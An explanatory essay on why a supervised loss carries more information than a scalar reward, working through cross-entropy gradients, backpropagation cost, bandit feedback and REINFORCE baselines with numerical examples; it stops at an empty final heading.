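# The difference between a scalar training objective and scalar feedback

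## Two meanings of "a scalar signal"

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are two of the main methods for training machine-learning systems. A supervised learner learns from examples that come with the correct answer, such as images of printed characters labeled with the characters they show. A reinforcement learner tries things and receives a score for what it did. Developers often use both on the same system. They train a large language model first to predict text that people have written, and later to produce responses that earn high scores.

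The term "scalar signal" can refer to the quantity that training tries to improve or to the information that the learner has to work with. A scalar is a single number, as opposed to a vector, which is a list of numbers. Supervised learners minimise a number called the loss, and reinforcement learners maximise one called the reward, so both methods have a scalar signal in the first sense. A supervised loss is scalar only in that sense, which is why the two methods need not train a learner equally well. If one number per attempt makes a reward uninformative, it doesn't follow that a loss is uninformative too. Nor does a loss's ability to train a network with billions of adjustable parts show that a reward could do so as easily.

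A *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which training changes. It takes an input and calculates *outputs*, such as a probability for each character that an image might show. The *training objective* is the single quantity that training is meant to minimize or maximize. In supervised learning, this is the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the *target*, the correct output supplied with the training example. In reinforcement learning, it is the expected reward, the average score across the outputs the model might produce. *Feedback* is what the learner receives after producing an output.

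The *gradient* of an objective is the list of rates at which the objective changes as each output, or each parameter, changes. The objective is one number, but its gradient has an entry for every output. Each entry gives a *per-output direction*, which shows whether to raise or lower that output and by how much. A score is *differentiable* when someone can calculate those rates. A *black-box reward* is a score that the learner can observe but whose formula and derivative it cannot use, like an exam mark with a secret marking scheme.

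### The size of an error and its direction

Andrew Barto explained the difference using vectors in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (1995). A supervised learner gets an error vector by comparing its outputs with the target. An evaluation of the learner's behaviour may equal the magnitude of that vector, Barto wrote, but "it does not include directional information telling the learner how to change its behavior".

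Suppose a model predicts the two coordinates at which a ball will land, and its prediction is 3 metres too far to the right and 4 metres too short. The error vector is (3, −4), and its magnitude is 5. Given just the magnitude, a learner can determine only that the correct spot is somewhere on a circle of radius 5 metres around its prediction. The squared error, the usual loss for this kind of task, is 25, and receiving that number alone would give the learner no more information. A supervised learner has more information because it computes the squared error from the error vector, which it can still use.

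Barto already worried that people would confuse the two. A neural network that learns from an error vector also makes an attempt and adjusts when it is wrong, which sounds like trial and error, so Barto preferred to call reinforcement learning "generate-and-test". The word "error" causes similar confusion. In *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, Steven Byrnes (2020) complains that it often means only that something went wrong, without specifying what. He contrasts the message "you messed up" with "you should have moved your leg".

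*Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) gives a more everyday example. Someone with poor mobile reception walks around, watching the signal indicator or asking "Do you hear me now?", until the call is clear enough or no better spot turns up. Each reading or reply indicates how good the reception is where the caller is standing, but not where it is best or which way to move, so the caller has to explore. In a supervised version of the task, the caller would get a set of example areas with the best spot in each one marked.

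Renaming the reward as a loss does not help the caller. If R(x) is the signal strength at location x and x* is the best location, the caller's loss at x is R(x*) − R(x), the signal missed by not standing at x*. This is a valid objective because it is a single number that equals zero at the best location. But a reading of three bars means a loss of zero if three bars is the most the area offers, and a loss of two if the best location gets five, and the caller cannot tell which. Barto and Dietterich point out that the learner would need to know x* to measure this loss, and would then have no reason to measure it.

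With many outputs, the missing direction matters more. A single evaluation of a complicated mechanism does not indicate which of its parts deserve the credit or the blame. Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, calls this difficulty structural credit assignment. Learning is still possible. Barto retells a game that the cybernetician Mikhail Tsetlin presented in 1965, in which players who cannot see one another each raise one or two fingers. A referee then pays each player a fixed sum with a probability that depends only on the percentage who raised one finger. If every player follows a good enough reinforcement learning rule, the group eventually settles on a percentage at which no small change would raise the probability of payment. The group gets there without any player finding out whether their own choice helped, because the effects of the other players' choices average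 out over many rounds.

### Why people merge the two

The usual descriptions of the difference are partly responsible for the confusion. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) presents reinforcement learning as a weaker form of supervised learning, in which the model has no explicit target and receives a scalar reward instead. Both points are true, but only the missing target separates the two methods, since the supervised loss is also a scalar. *The New Associationism* (2026) also blurs the distinction, by describing labelled data as a way of evaluating how well a system is performing. Labelled data does allow that, but it also contains the correct answers.

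Others merge the two deliberately. In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses "reinforcement learning" for all techniques that depend on concrete feedback, such as prediction accuracy or the score in a game. He includes anything that uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction the gradient indicates. Supervised learning therefore counts, because a loss function and a set of data can define rewards. Christiano knows that this is much broader than ordinary usage, but it suits his purpose of distinguishing problems that have a number to optimise from those that don't. He still treats supervised learning as an important special case, in which the information the algorithm receives does not depend on what the algorithm does, so it need not explore and can reuse its data. Concluding from the broad term that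 a loss provides no more information than a reward ignores this qualification. Christiano cites Barto for the point that any supervised task can become a reinforcement learning task. Barto and Dietterich make the same point, but add that it is unclear why anyone would want to convert the task, because the new problem is harder.

There is also a mathematical reason, now popular in work on language models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make a reference response more probable. A policy gradient method has the model sample its own responses and makes each more or less likely according to its reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) shows that the supervised fine-tuning gradient can be written as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the sampled response matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, and each sample is weighted by one divided by the probability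 the model gave it. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds on a similar identity, with the reward of the reference answer fixed at 1.

The identity is correct, and it led Wu and colleagues to cancel the weight by multiplying the loss for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the model's probability for it. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 15.92% to 31.58%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 18.01%. But the two learners don't receive the same information, even though their averages are equal. Suppose the model gives the reference response a probability of one in a thousand. A learner that had only the reward would receive 999 zeros for every 1, on average, and would multiply that rare success by a thousand. The supervised learner has the reference response and can calculate the same average directly from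 it. For a response hundreds of words long, the probability of an exact match may be so small that the reward-only learner would never produce one. Wu and colleagues call the reinforcement learning description only a theoretical lens, and their method still trains on the reference responses.

### Known loss

*Watchword*, a blog post by the machine-learning researcher John Langford, reports that the field uses "supervised learning" in two senses. The looser sense covers any source of information about what the right choice is. The narrower sense, which Langford prefers, is "known loss", meaning that the learner knows the loss of each choice it could have made. The looser sense makes Langford uncomfortable because it includes reinforcement learning, which leaves the field with two terms for one thing and none for the narrower sense.

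The difference can be stated exactly when the loss function is known. Barto and Dietterich's example of a supervised task is recognising the 95 printable characters of a computer keyboard, with a loss of 0 for the right character and 1 for any other. If the model guesses "q" and the label is "g", the learner can use the label to work out the loss for all 95 characters. If it is told only that "q" is wrong, it learns the loss for "q" and still has 94 candidates. A learner that started with no knowledge and could keep guessing at the same image would need 48 guesses on average to find the right character. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) write the supervised loss as Δ(y*, ·), where y* is the target and the dot stands for any prediction. They write the other kind of feedback as δ(x, y), which exists only for the outputs y that the system actually tried on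 input x.

Researchers call this second kind bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, where a player sees the payout only for the lever they pulled. The opposite is full feedback, which does not require a teacher. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of an investor who buys one stock and can look up how all the others did.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) writes a learner's expected payoff as the sum, over all options, of each option's payoff times the probability of choosing it. With payoffs of 2, 5 and 1 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 2.7. Moving one percentage point of probability from the first option to the second loses 0.02 and gains 0.05. The objective changes with each probability at a rate equal to that option's payoff, so the gradient is the list 2, 5, 1. The objective is the same single number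 under full and bandit feedback, but the learner sees different information. Under full feedback, it sees the whole list and can tell that the second option deserves more probability. Under bandit feedback, a learner that picked the first option sees only the 2 and can't tell whether that is good or bad.

How many extra mistakes this causes depends on the number of options. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) takes a deterministic method that makes at most r mistakes when it is given the right answers, and turns it into a randomised learner that is told only whether its own guess was right. With k options, the new learner makes at most on the order of k times r mistakes. It runs many copies of the original method, each assuming a different set of right answers, and learns which copies to rely on. With two options the increase is small, because if one answer is wrong,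 the other must be right. With 95 it may be serious. A language model's options are all the responses it could write, so a bound that grows with k is too large to be useful.

### Four questions inside one word

People who call a signal scalar may be answering any of four questions: whether the objective is one number, whether the feedback reveals the target, whether the learner can differentiate the score, and how often feedback arrives. The objective has been one number in every case so far, and it almost has to be, since training requires some way to rank one setting of the parameters above another. Since all the learners share this property, it cannot explain why one learns faster than another.

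*Target richness* is how much the feedback reveals about which output would have been right, beyond how good the given one was. A label reveals the right output completely, while a verdict of "wrong" reveals a great deal about it when there are two options and very little when there are 95.

Target and derivative often come together, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. The loss of 0 or 1 in the character example has a known target but no useful derivative, because a slight change in the model's outputs usually leaves its top choice, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Supervised learners avoid this problem by training on a smoother loss. With a formula for signal strength at every location, the caller with bad reception would have a derivative but no target. The caller could calculate which direction to move from any spot to improve the signal, even if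 no one had marked the best spot.

A vector of feedback is not always enough either. Barto describes a simulated arm whose controller sets six numbers that shape the forces on the joints. After each reach, the experimenters know exactly how far the hand missed in each direction. But this error vector doesn't show how to change the six numbers, because it measures error in the hand's position, not in the controller's outputs. A model of how the arm responds to its controls could convert one kind of error into the other. The experimenters instead gave the controller a single score, which was highest when the hand reached the right place and stopped there. After a few thousand movements, the arm reached with reasonable accuracy.

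The question of timing comes up most in long tasks. In Barto and Dietterich's chess example, the reward is zero after every move until the last, and then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, so the player must work out which moves mattered. The same issue arises with language models. Supervised fine-tuning supplies a target for every token of the reference response, but a common approach in reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats a whole response as one action with one score and applies that score to every token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rightly gives delay as one reason why reinforcement learning is often harder than supervised learning, but delay is a separate problem from the missing target. A chess coach who rated every move out of ten as it was played would remove the delay, but the player still wouldn't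 know the better move. If the coach instead waited until the game ended and then showed the best move in each position, the player would get every target, but with the delay still in place.

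## How one loss number gives a correction for every output

Suppose a model outputs y = 3 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − d)², where d is the target. If the loss is 2, the output is off by 2, so the target is either 1 or 5. Squaring the error removes its sign, so a learner that received only the loss could not tell whether to raise or lower the output. A supervised learner also has the target, so it can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is y − d. If the target is 1, the derivative is 2, so raising the output would raise the loss and the output should go down. If the target is 5, the derivative is −2 and the output should go up.

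When a network has many outputs, many more different errors can produce the same loss. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, analyse a network with M outputs and a loss of ½|y − d|², half the squared length of the error vector. With 100 outputs, a loss of 2 still means that the output vector is a distance of 2 from the target. The whole error might be in one output, or every output might be off by 0.2, some too high and others too low. The second case alone has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of signs, or about 10³⁰. Subtracting the target from the output vector gives a separate correction for each of the 100 outputs, so the learner doesn't have to infer them from the loss.

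### A correction for each option

Language models and most classifiers choose among options, and their usual loss is the cross-entropy. The model gives each option i a raw number zᵢ, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss is L = −ln p꜀, where p꜀ is the probability the model gave to the correct option, c. It is 0 if the model was certain of the correct option, and it grows without limit as p꜀ approaches 0. Supervised learning uses this loss instead of a count of wrong answers. Lecture slides from UC Berkeley show that the gradient of such a count is 0 everywhere except at the point where the model's answer flips.

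To find the gradient of the cross-entropy, substitute the softmax formula into the loss:

L = −z꜀ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the loss with respect to one logit, zᵢ, is the sum of the contributions from the two terms. The first term contributes −1 if i is the correct option and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ. The derivative is therefore pᵢ − yᵢ, where y now stands for the target, a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. Every option gets a correction equal to its predicted probability minus its target probability.

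If a model gives four options the probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and option 2 is correct, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.609 and the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.5, −0.8, 0.2, 0.1). If option 3 is correct, the loss is still 1.609, but the gradient is (0.5, 0.2, −0.8, 0.1). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so in each case it raises the correct option's logit, which has the negative entry, and lowers the other three. It lowers option 1's logit the most because the model gave that option the highest probability.

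If option 2 is correct and the learner subtracts this gradient from the logits once, the probabilities become about (0.30, 0.44, 0.16, 0.09) and the loss falls to 0.81. If option 3 were correct, the same change would raise the loss to 1.81. A learner given only the loss of 1.609 would have no basis for choosing between the two corrections.

The example depends on two options having the same probability. A loss of 0.693 could come only from option 1 and a loss of 2.303 only from option 4, so anyone who knew the formula and the model's probabilities could work out the label from either loss. But a learner with a black-box reward does not have the formula. Training software also usually averages the loss over thousands of examples, and nobody could recover thousands of labels from one average.

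The gradient for a single example, however, always reveals the label, because only the correct option has a negative entry. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) uses this to attack privacy. Organisations sometimes train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of data, assuming this keeps the data private. The attack looks in the gradients of the last layer's weights for the one option whose sign differs from the rest. Over 1,000 runs, it recovered the label every time on three image datasets with 10, 100 and 5,749 categories. An earlier method, which searched for an invented image and label that produced a similar gradient, found the right label in 79% to 90% of cases. The attack needs a separate gradient for each example, since averaging mixes the signs.

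### From the outputs to the parameters

Training changes a model's parameters, which changes the logits. If we know how fast the loss changes with each logit, the chain rule lets us calculate how fast it changes with each parameter. For example, a small increase in a parameter might raise a logit by half as much, while the loss rises at a rate of 0.2 as that logit rises. The loss then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 as the parameter rises. If a parameter affects the loss by several routes, their contributions are added together.

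Suppose the last layer of the four-option model receives a *hidden state* of two numbers, 1 and 2, from the layer before. It calculates each option's logit by multiplying each number by its own weight, then adding the two products and a constant. The weights are (1, 0) for option 1, (2, 1) for option 2, (0, 1) for option 3 and (1, −1) for option 4, and the constants are whatever values produce the probabilities above.

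The derivative for each weight is its option's correction times the number the weight multiplies. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives this formula for language models. If option 2 is correct, the derivatives for its two weights are −0.8 × 1 = −0.8 and −0.8 × 2 = −1.6. Both weights should rise, the second twice as fast because it multiplies a number twice as large.

Each hidden number affects all four logits, so its derivative is a sum over all four. For the first hidden number, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.8) × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = −1. If an earlier layer produced that hidden number by multiplying an input of 0.5 by a weight of 2, the derivative for that weight is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The same steps repeat back through every earlier layer.

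| | Option 2 is correct | Option 3 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| Derivatives for the four logits | 0.5, −0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.8, 0.1 |
| Derivatives for option 2's two weights | −0.8, −1.6 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Derivatives for the two hidden numbers | −1, −0.7 | 1, −0.7 |
| Derivative for the earlier weight | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The earlier weight should go up in one case and down in the other, although the loss is identical. The value 1.609 is not used in any of the calculations below it. Adding 100 to the loss would make it 101.609 but leave every derivative the same, because a constant does not change with the parameters. Kakade's lecture notes, *Auto-Differentiation and Computation Graphs*, start the backward calculation from 1, the rate at which the loss changes with respect to itself. Developers watch the loss to see how training is going, but a plain gradient update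 would be the same if the loss were never displayed. A policy gradient method does need the value of its score, because it multiplies a p − y term by the reward, as queelius explains in *Reinforcement Learning Is Cross-Entropy, Reweighted by Reward*.

Machine-learning researchers call this backward calculation *backpropagation*. It became popular mainly through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). According to the survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), it is essentially a case of a more general technique, reverse-mode differentiation, that several people invented independently. One of them was the Finnish computer scientist Seppo Linnainmaa, who recalled having the idea in a Copenhagen park in 1970 (Griewank, 2012, *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*). He used it to estimate how rounding errors affect the result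 of a long calculation, a similar problem because it also involves working out how much each intermediate number affects the final one.

### The cost of a gradient

The optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, quoted by Griewank, said that calculating a function and its gradient usually takes 1.5 times as much computation as calculating the function alone. Nudging each parameter separately and recalculating the loss to see how much it changed takes n + 1 evaluations for n parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need a billion and one. In 1982, Wolfe called it a common misconception that gradients have to take this much computation.

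Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that calculating a function together with all its derivatives takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as calculating the function alone, or at most four times as many operations if additions and subtractions count too. This holds for any function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, however many inputs it has.

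A single multiplication shows where the factor of three comes from. Suppose one step of the calculation is c = a × b, and the backward pass has already found r, the rate at which the loss changes with c. The rate for a is then r × b, and the rate for b is r × a, so the backward pass adds two multiplications to the original one, making three in total. Every other basic operation also adds only a small, fixed amount of backward work, so the total depends on how long the calculation is and not on how many parameters go into it. Kakade extends the argument to functions such as exponentials and logarithms, and gives a limit of five times the original running time, provided that the derivative of each such function takes no more than five times as long to compute as the function itself.

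Working backwards also avoids repetition. Griewank describes a tiny calculation with two inputs and three steps, in which the second input affects the result by three routes. Multiplying the derivatives along each route and adding the products gives the correct derivative for that input, but the number of routes typically grows exponentially with the depth of the calculation. The backward pass starts from the result, finds the derivative for each intermediate number once, and reuses it for everything that feeds into that number.

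This efficiency depends on having a single number at the end. If a calculation has m results and the learner wants the derivative of each one with respect to every parameter, the upper bound on the computation grows in proportion to m. Griewank's example multiplies n inputs by n constants, adds the products, takes the sine of the sum and multiplies that by each of m more constants to give m results. With n and m both equal to 1,000, this takes about 2,000 multiplications, but there are a million derivatives, and no method can produce a million different numbers in 2,000 steps. Combining all the errors into one loss therefore allows the learner to find a useful correction for every parameter without first finding how each output depends on each parameter. People can easily miss this benefit when they treat a scalar objective as a weakness.

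The main drawback is memory use. The backward pass needs the intermediate numbers from the forward pass in reverse order, so the simplest version stores all of them. Griewank notes that a program can save memory by storing some of these numbers and recalculating the rest.

In *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*, Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) timed the loss calculation with and without the gradient for the last layer of Gemma 2 (2B), a small language model from Google, on a batch of 8,192 tokens. With a standard implementation, the loss alone took 82 milliseconds, and the loss and gradient together took 208, about two and a half times as long. With 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 2,304 hidden numbers, the layer has about 590 million weights, each with its own derivative. Estimating those derivatives by nudging one weight at a time, at 82 milliseconds each, would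 take about a year and a half. The standard implementation needed 28 gigabytes of memory. Wijmans and colleagues cut this to about 1.2 gigabytes by recalculating the logits in small blocks instead of storing them.

### How much information a long gradient contains

A gradient with 590 million entries may look like an enormous amount of information, but the learner calculates nearly all of it from things it already had. In the four-option example, the model had its probabilities before the label arrived. The label determined only where to subtract the 1. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gets a correction for each of 100,000 logits, yet picking out one token from 100,000 takes at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits on average. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

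*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to make the same point about a whole training run. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model and agree on a training procedure. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She could send Bob the trained parameters, which might take billions of bits, or she could send just the labels, one at a time. With the labels, Bob can repeat each update and finish with exactly the same model. Every gradient in the run therefore came from the labels and things Bob already had.

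The loss measures how long Alice's messages need to be. If Alice and the receiver use the model's predictions to design an efficient code, a label to which the model assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the cross-entropy loss converted from nats to bits. The loss of 1.609 in the four-option example equals 2.32 bits. That is slightly more than the 2 bits Alice would need to send a number from 1 to 4, because the model assigned the correct option a probability of 0.2, while a uniform guess would have assigned it 0.25.

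Several experiments confirm that a gradient with more entries need not teach a model more. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, trained small language models on text made of 256 possible symbols and added output options that were never correct. With 4,096 options instead of 256, the gradient on the logits had sixteen times as many entries, but the average loss on new text rose only from 2.259 to 2.264. Wijmans and colleagues found that most entries in a real model's gradient are too small to matter. The probability of about the 50th most likely token was already too small for the computer's number format to add reliably. Skipping blocks of such entries did not visibly affect fine-tuning, but it harmed pretraining because rare tokens received no correction. For pretraining, Wijmans and colleagues therefore kept the full gradient for the last layer's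 weights.

Counting labels can be as misleading as counting gradient entries. Murugan trained a simple model to learn a fixed pairing between symbols from sequences that each repeated a single symbol. One version saw 128 independently drawn sequences of length 1 for each symbol and reached 100% accuracy. Another saw two sequences of length 64, which also contain 128 labels, and reached 26.6%. The repeated labels produced copies of the same gradient. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about training a language model on a teacher model's feedback for every token it writes: different tokens may produce nearly the same update. New information may also not be useful. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) suggests that only a fraction of the bits a model absorbs in supervised fine-tuning are relevant to the task.

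Researchers also disagree about how much of the gradient reaches the rest of the model. In the worked example, four corrections on the logits became two on the hidden state, because the hidden state had only two numbers. Language models compress the gradient in the same way on a much larger scale. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured five families of models and found that 95% to 99% of the length of the logit gradient cancels out on the way back. They argue that this slows learning. They trained eight models of about two billion parameters, restricting the last layer to between 32 and 4,096 independent directions. The model with 4,096 directions needed a sixteenth of the training data to reach the final loss of the model with 32.

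Murugan accepts the measurement but objects that restricting the last layer also limits the predictions a model can make. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the directions in the backward signal alone raised the loss by 0.059, while halving them in the layer itself raised it by 0.180. The part of the gradient that cancels out before the hidden state is still useful for updating the last layer's own weights. When Murugan removed it from those updates in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.625. Murugan's models are almost a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's, and the effect might be different at scale. Still, Godey and Artzi's experiment cannot separate the effect of a restricted backward signal from that of limited predictions, and their percentages measure the length of a vector, not how much information the model lost.

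A single label can occasionally give far more information than the number of options suggests because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, one example may rule out many possible rules at once. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. A label of "yes" identifies the rule, which removes 10 bits of uncertainty. But the learner should expect a "yes" only once in 1,024 times, and a "no" eliminates just one rule. The label provides about a hundredth of a bit on average, so the usual limit of one bit for a yes-or-no label still holds as an average.

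A label has much less of an advantage over a score when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, answers "yes" and learns that this is wrong, it can calculate the full gradient, (0.7, −0.7), as if it had received the label. The advantage returns with more options. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* shows that for some tasks, mistakes must increase in proportion to the number of options, even for learners that choose at random. Even with two options, the learner can calculate the gradient only if it knows that the score means "wrong". If it received a score of 0.3 on an unknown scale, it could not tell whether to switch to "no" or keep answering "yes".

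## What can be learned from the score alone

Suppose the four-option model is given the same input again. Its probabilities are still (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and option 2 is still correct, but the learner is not shown the label. The model samples an option according to its probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. The learner has no target and cannot differentiate the reward, but it can still learn from the reward by differentiating the model's probabilities.

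### REINFORCE

The standard method for this situation is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Its objective is the expected reward,

J = Σₐ pₐrₐ

where rₐ is the reward for option a. Here J is 0.2, the probability of drawing option 2. Changing a logit changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the learner needs to know how fast each pₐ changes with each logit.

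The cross-entropy calculation already contains the answer. The derivative of ln pₐ with respect to the logits is onehot(a) − p, where onehot(a) is a list with a 1 for option a and a 0 for each of the others. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity, so the derivative of pₐ itself is pₐ(onehot(a) − p). The gradient of the objective is therefore

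Σₐ pₐrₐ(onehot(a) − p)

Calculating this sum directly would require the reward for every option, and the learner sees only one. But the sum weights each option by pₐ, which is also how often the model draws it. The gradient is thus the average of r(onehot(a) − p) over many draws, and each draw supplies one term. After drawing option a, REINFORCE adds the following to the logits, multiplied by a learning rate:

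(r − b)(onehot(a) − p)

Here b is the *baseline*, which the learner subtracts from the reward. We set it to 0 for now. If the model draws option 2, the update is (−0.5, 0.8, −0.2, −0.1), exactly what a supervised learner would add to the logits after seeing the label. If it draws any other option, as it does four times in five, the reward is 0 and so is the update. On average the update is (−0.10, 0.16, −0.04, −0.02), or 0.2 times the supervised one.

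queelius describes the method as using the action taken as if it were the label. This explains why a black-box reward does not make backpropagation useless. The learner cannot calculate how the reward changes with the output, but it can calculate how the probability of the chosen output changes with every parameter in the network. Williams shows that if all the randomness is in the output, an ordinary backward pass does this. When the model draws option 2 and earns a reward of 1, the hidden layers get the same corrections as they would from the label.

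Williams also considers networks in which every unit behaves randomly and receives the same reward. Each unit learns from experience how changes in its own output affect the reward, ignoring even its connections to other units. Methods that add noise to the weights also don't need the network's derivatives.

### What the baseline does

Subtracting a baseline b changes the individual updates but not their average, as long as b does not depend on which option the model drew. The subtraction adds −b(onehot(a) − p) to each update, and the average of onehot(a) over many draws is p, so the extra term averages to zero. A common baseline is the average reward, which is 0.2 here.

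| Option drawn | Probability | Update with b = 0 | Update with b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.10, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.2 | −0.5, 0.8, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.40, 0.64, −0.16, −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.04, −0.16, 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.04, 0.04, −0.18 |
| Average | | −0.10, 0.16, −0.04, −0.02 | −0.10, 0.16, −0.04, −0.02 |

With the baseline, the model also learns a little from failures. When it draws option 3 and fails, the update lowers option 3's logit and raises the other three. Option 1's logit rises most, although option 1 is also wrong, because the model already gave it the highest probability of the three. The score indicates that probability should move away from option 3, but not where it should go.

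We can measure the noise by how many draws the learner must average before the typical error is a tenth of the length of the true average update. The learner needs 400 draws with b = 0 and about 270 with b = 0.2. An exercise sheet by Döring, Ferdinand and Klein gives the baseline with the least variance as the average of the reward times the squared length of onehot(a) − p, divided by the average of that squared length. In this example that baseline is 0.285, which reduces the number of draws only to about 258. This fits with simulations that Williams reports, in which learning was only slightly faster with a variance-minimising baseline than with the average reward.

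A baseline matters much more when the rewards are far from zero. Suppose the evaluator gives 101 for a correct answer and 100 for a wrong one. The average update is the same as before, but with b = 0 the learner makes a large change after every draw. Drawing option 1, for example, adds (50, −20, −20, −10) to the logits. The learner can tell which option is better only from the small differences between these large changes, so it would need almost 18 million draws to reach the same accuracy. Setting b to the new average reward, 100.2, brings the number back to about 270. By contrast, adding 100 to a supervised loss doesn't change any of the corrections.

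McGill University's lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) show a milder version of this problem. The task has ten options, with rewards averaging about 4. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that used its running average reward as the baseline chose the best option more often than one with no baseline. A learner without a baseline may even settle permanently on the wrong option. Williams considers a model with two options whose rewards are both positive. If the baseline b is 0, the model becomes more likely to repeat whichever option it has just drawn, so an unlucky run of draws can make the worse option nearly certain. If b lies between the two rewards, every update favours the better option.

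### Objective and feedback

The average update in REINFORCE with b = 0 is only a fifth as large as in supervised learning because of the objective. Unlike in supervised learning, individual updates also vary at random because of the feedback.

Supervised learning with cross-entropy maximises ln p꜀, the log-probability of the correct option. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 maximises p꜀, the expected accuracy. The derivative of p꜀ is p꜀ times the derivative of ln p꜀, so maximising expected accuracy gives an update 0.2 times as large here, where p꜀ is 0.2. Using the label to maximise expected accuracy directly would scale the update by the same factor, but without any noise.

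If a reward of 1 always means "correct", a learner that doesn't see the label can also estimate the gradient of the log-probability by dividing the reward by the probability of the option it drew. Wu and colleagues found that this weighting is implicit in supervised fine-tuning.

| | Learner sees the label | Learner sees only the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises log-probability | (−0.5, 0.8, −0.2, −0.1) every time | (−2.5, 4, −1, −0.5) one time in five, otherwise nothing |
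| Maximises expected accuracy | (−0.10, 0.16, −0.04, −0.02) every time | (−0.5, 0.8, −0.2, −0.1) one time in five, otherwise nothing |

The two entries in each row have the same average. Only the column determines whether the learner has to wait for a lucky draw.

The factor of 0.2 is the model's probability for the correct answer, so it differs between inputs. Multiplying the learning rate by five would cancel it only where that probability is 0.2. Suppose the model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.001. The gradient on the second answer's logit is about twice as large as on the first's under cross-entropy, but about 250 times smaller under expected accuracy, so a learner that maximises expected accuracy learns little from the inputs on which the model is most wrong.

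Suppose that, for the second input, the correct option has a probability of 0.001, the other three share the rest equally, and the learning rate is 1. A supervised learner given the label at every step needs six steps to raise the correct option's probability above one half. A learner that is also given the label but maximises expected accuracy needs about 760, because its first updates are a thousand times smaller.

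A REINFORCE learner with b = 0 also needs six successful draws, since each success produces the supervised update. The first success takes 1,000 draws on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 draws contain none. A different objective or learning rate would not shorten this wait. The probability of success then rises to 0.0038, so the second takes about 265 more draws, the third about 70, and the last three fewer than 30 combined. The total is about 1,360 draws, and nearly three quarters of them come before the model has learned anything.

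### When "wrong" reveals the answer

When there are two options and the reward always shows whether the choice was right, a single failure is as informative as a label. But if the rewards are random, a failure is much weaker evidence. Sutton and Barto (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task in which one action succeeds 10% of the time and the other 20%. A learner that takes every failure as evidence for the other action keeps switching between them, because both usually fail. In a second task, the actions succeed 80% and 90% of the time, and a learner that takes every success as evidence that it chose correctly can easily get stuck on the worse one. Across 2,000 simulated runs of each task, a learner that counted these inferred correct answers as labels chose the better action only slightly more than half the time.

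Sutton and Barto also tested an older rule that makes an action more likely after it succeeds and changes nothing after it fails. It learned slowly on both tasks and eventually did very well only on the first. Williams shows that this rule is a form of REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, which helps to explain the results. When both actions nearly always succeed, the rule strengthens whichever action the learner tries, much as if both rewards were positive. The feedback in these tasks is a single bit, as it is when a reliable teacher marks a yes-or-no answer, but what the learner can infer from that bit about the right answer depends on how the evaluator produces it.

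### From labels to rewards and back

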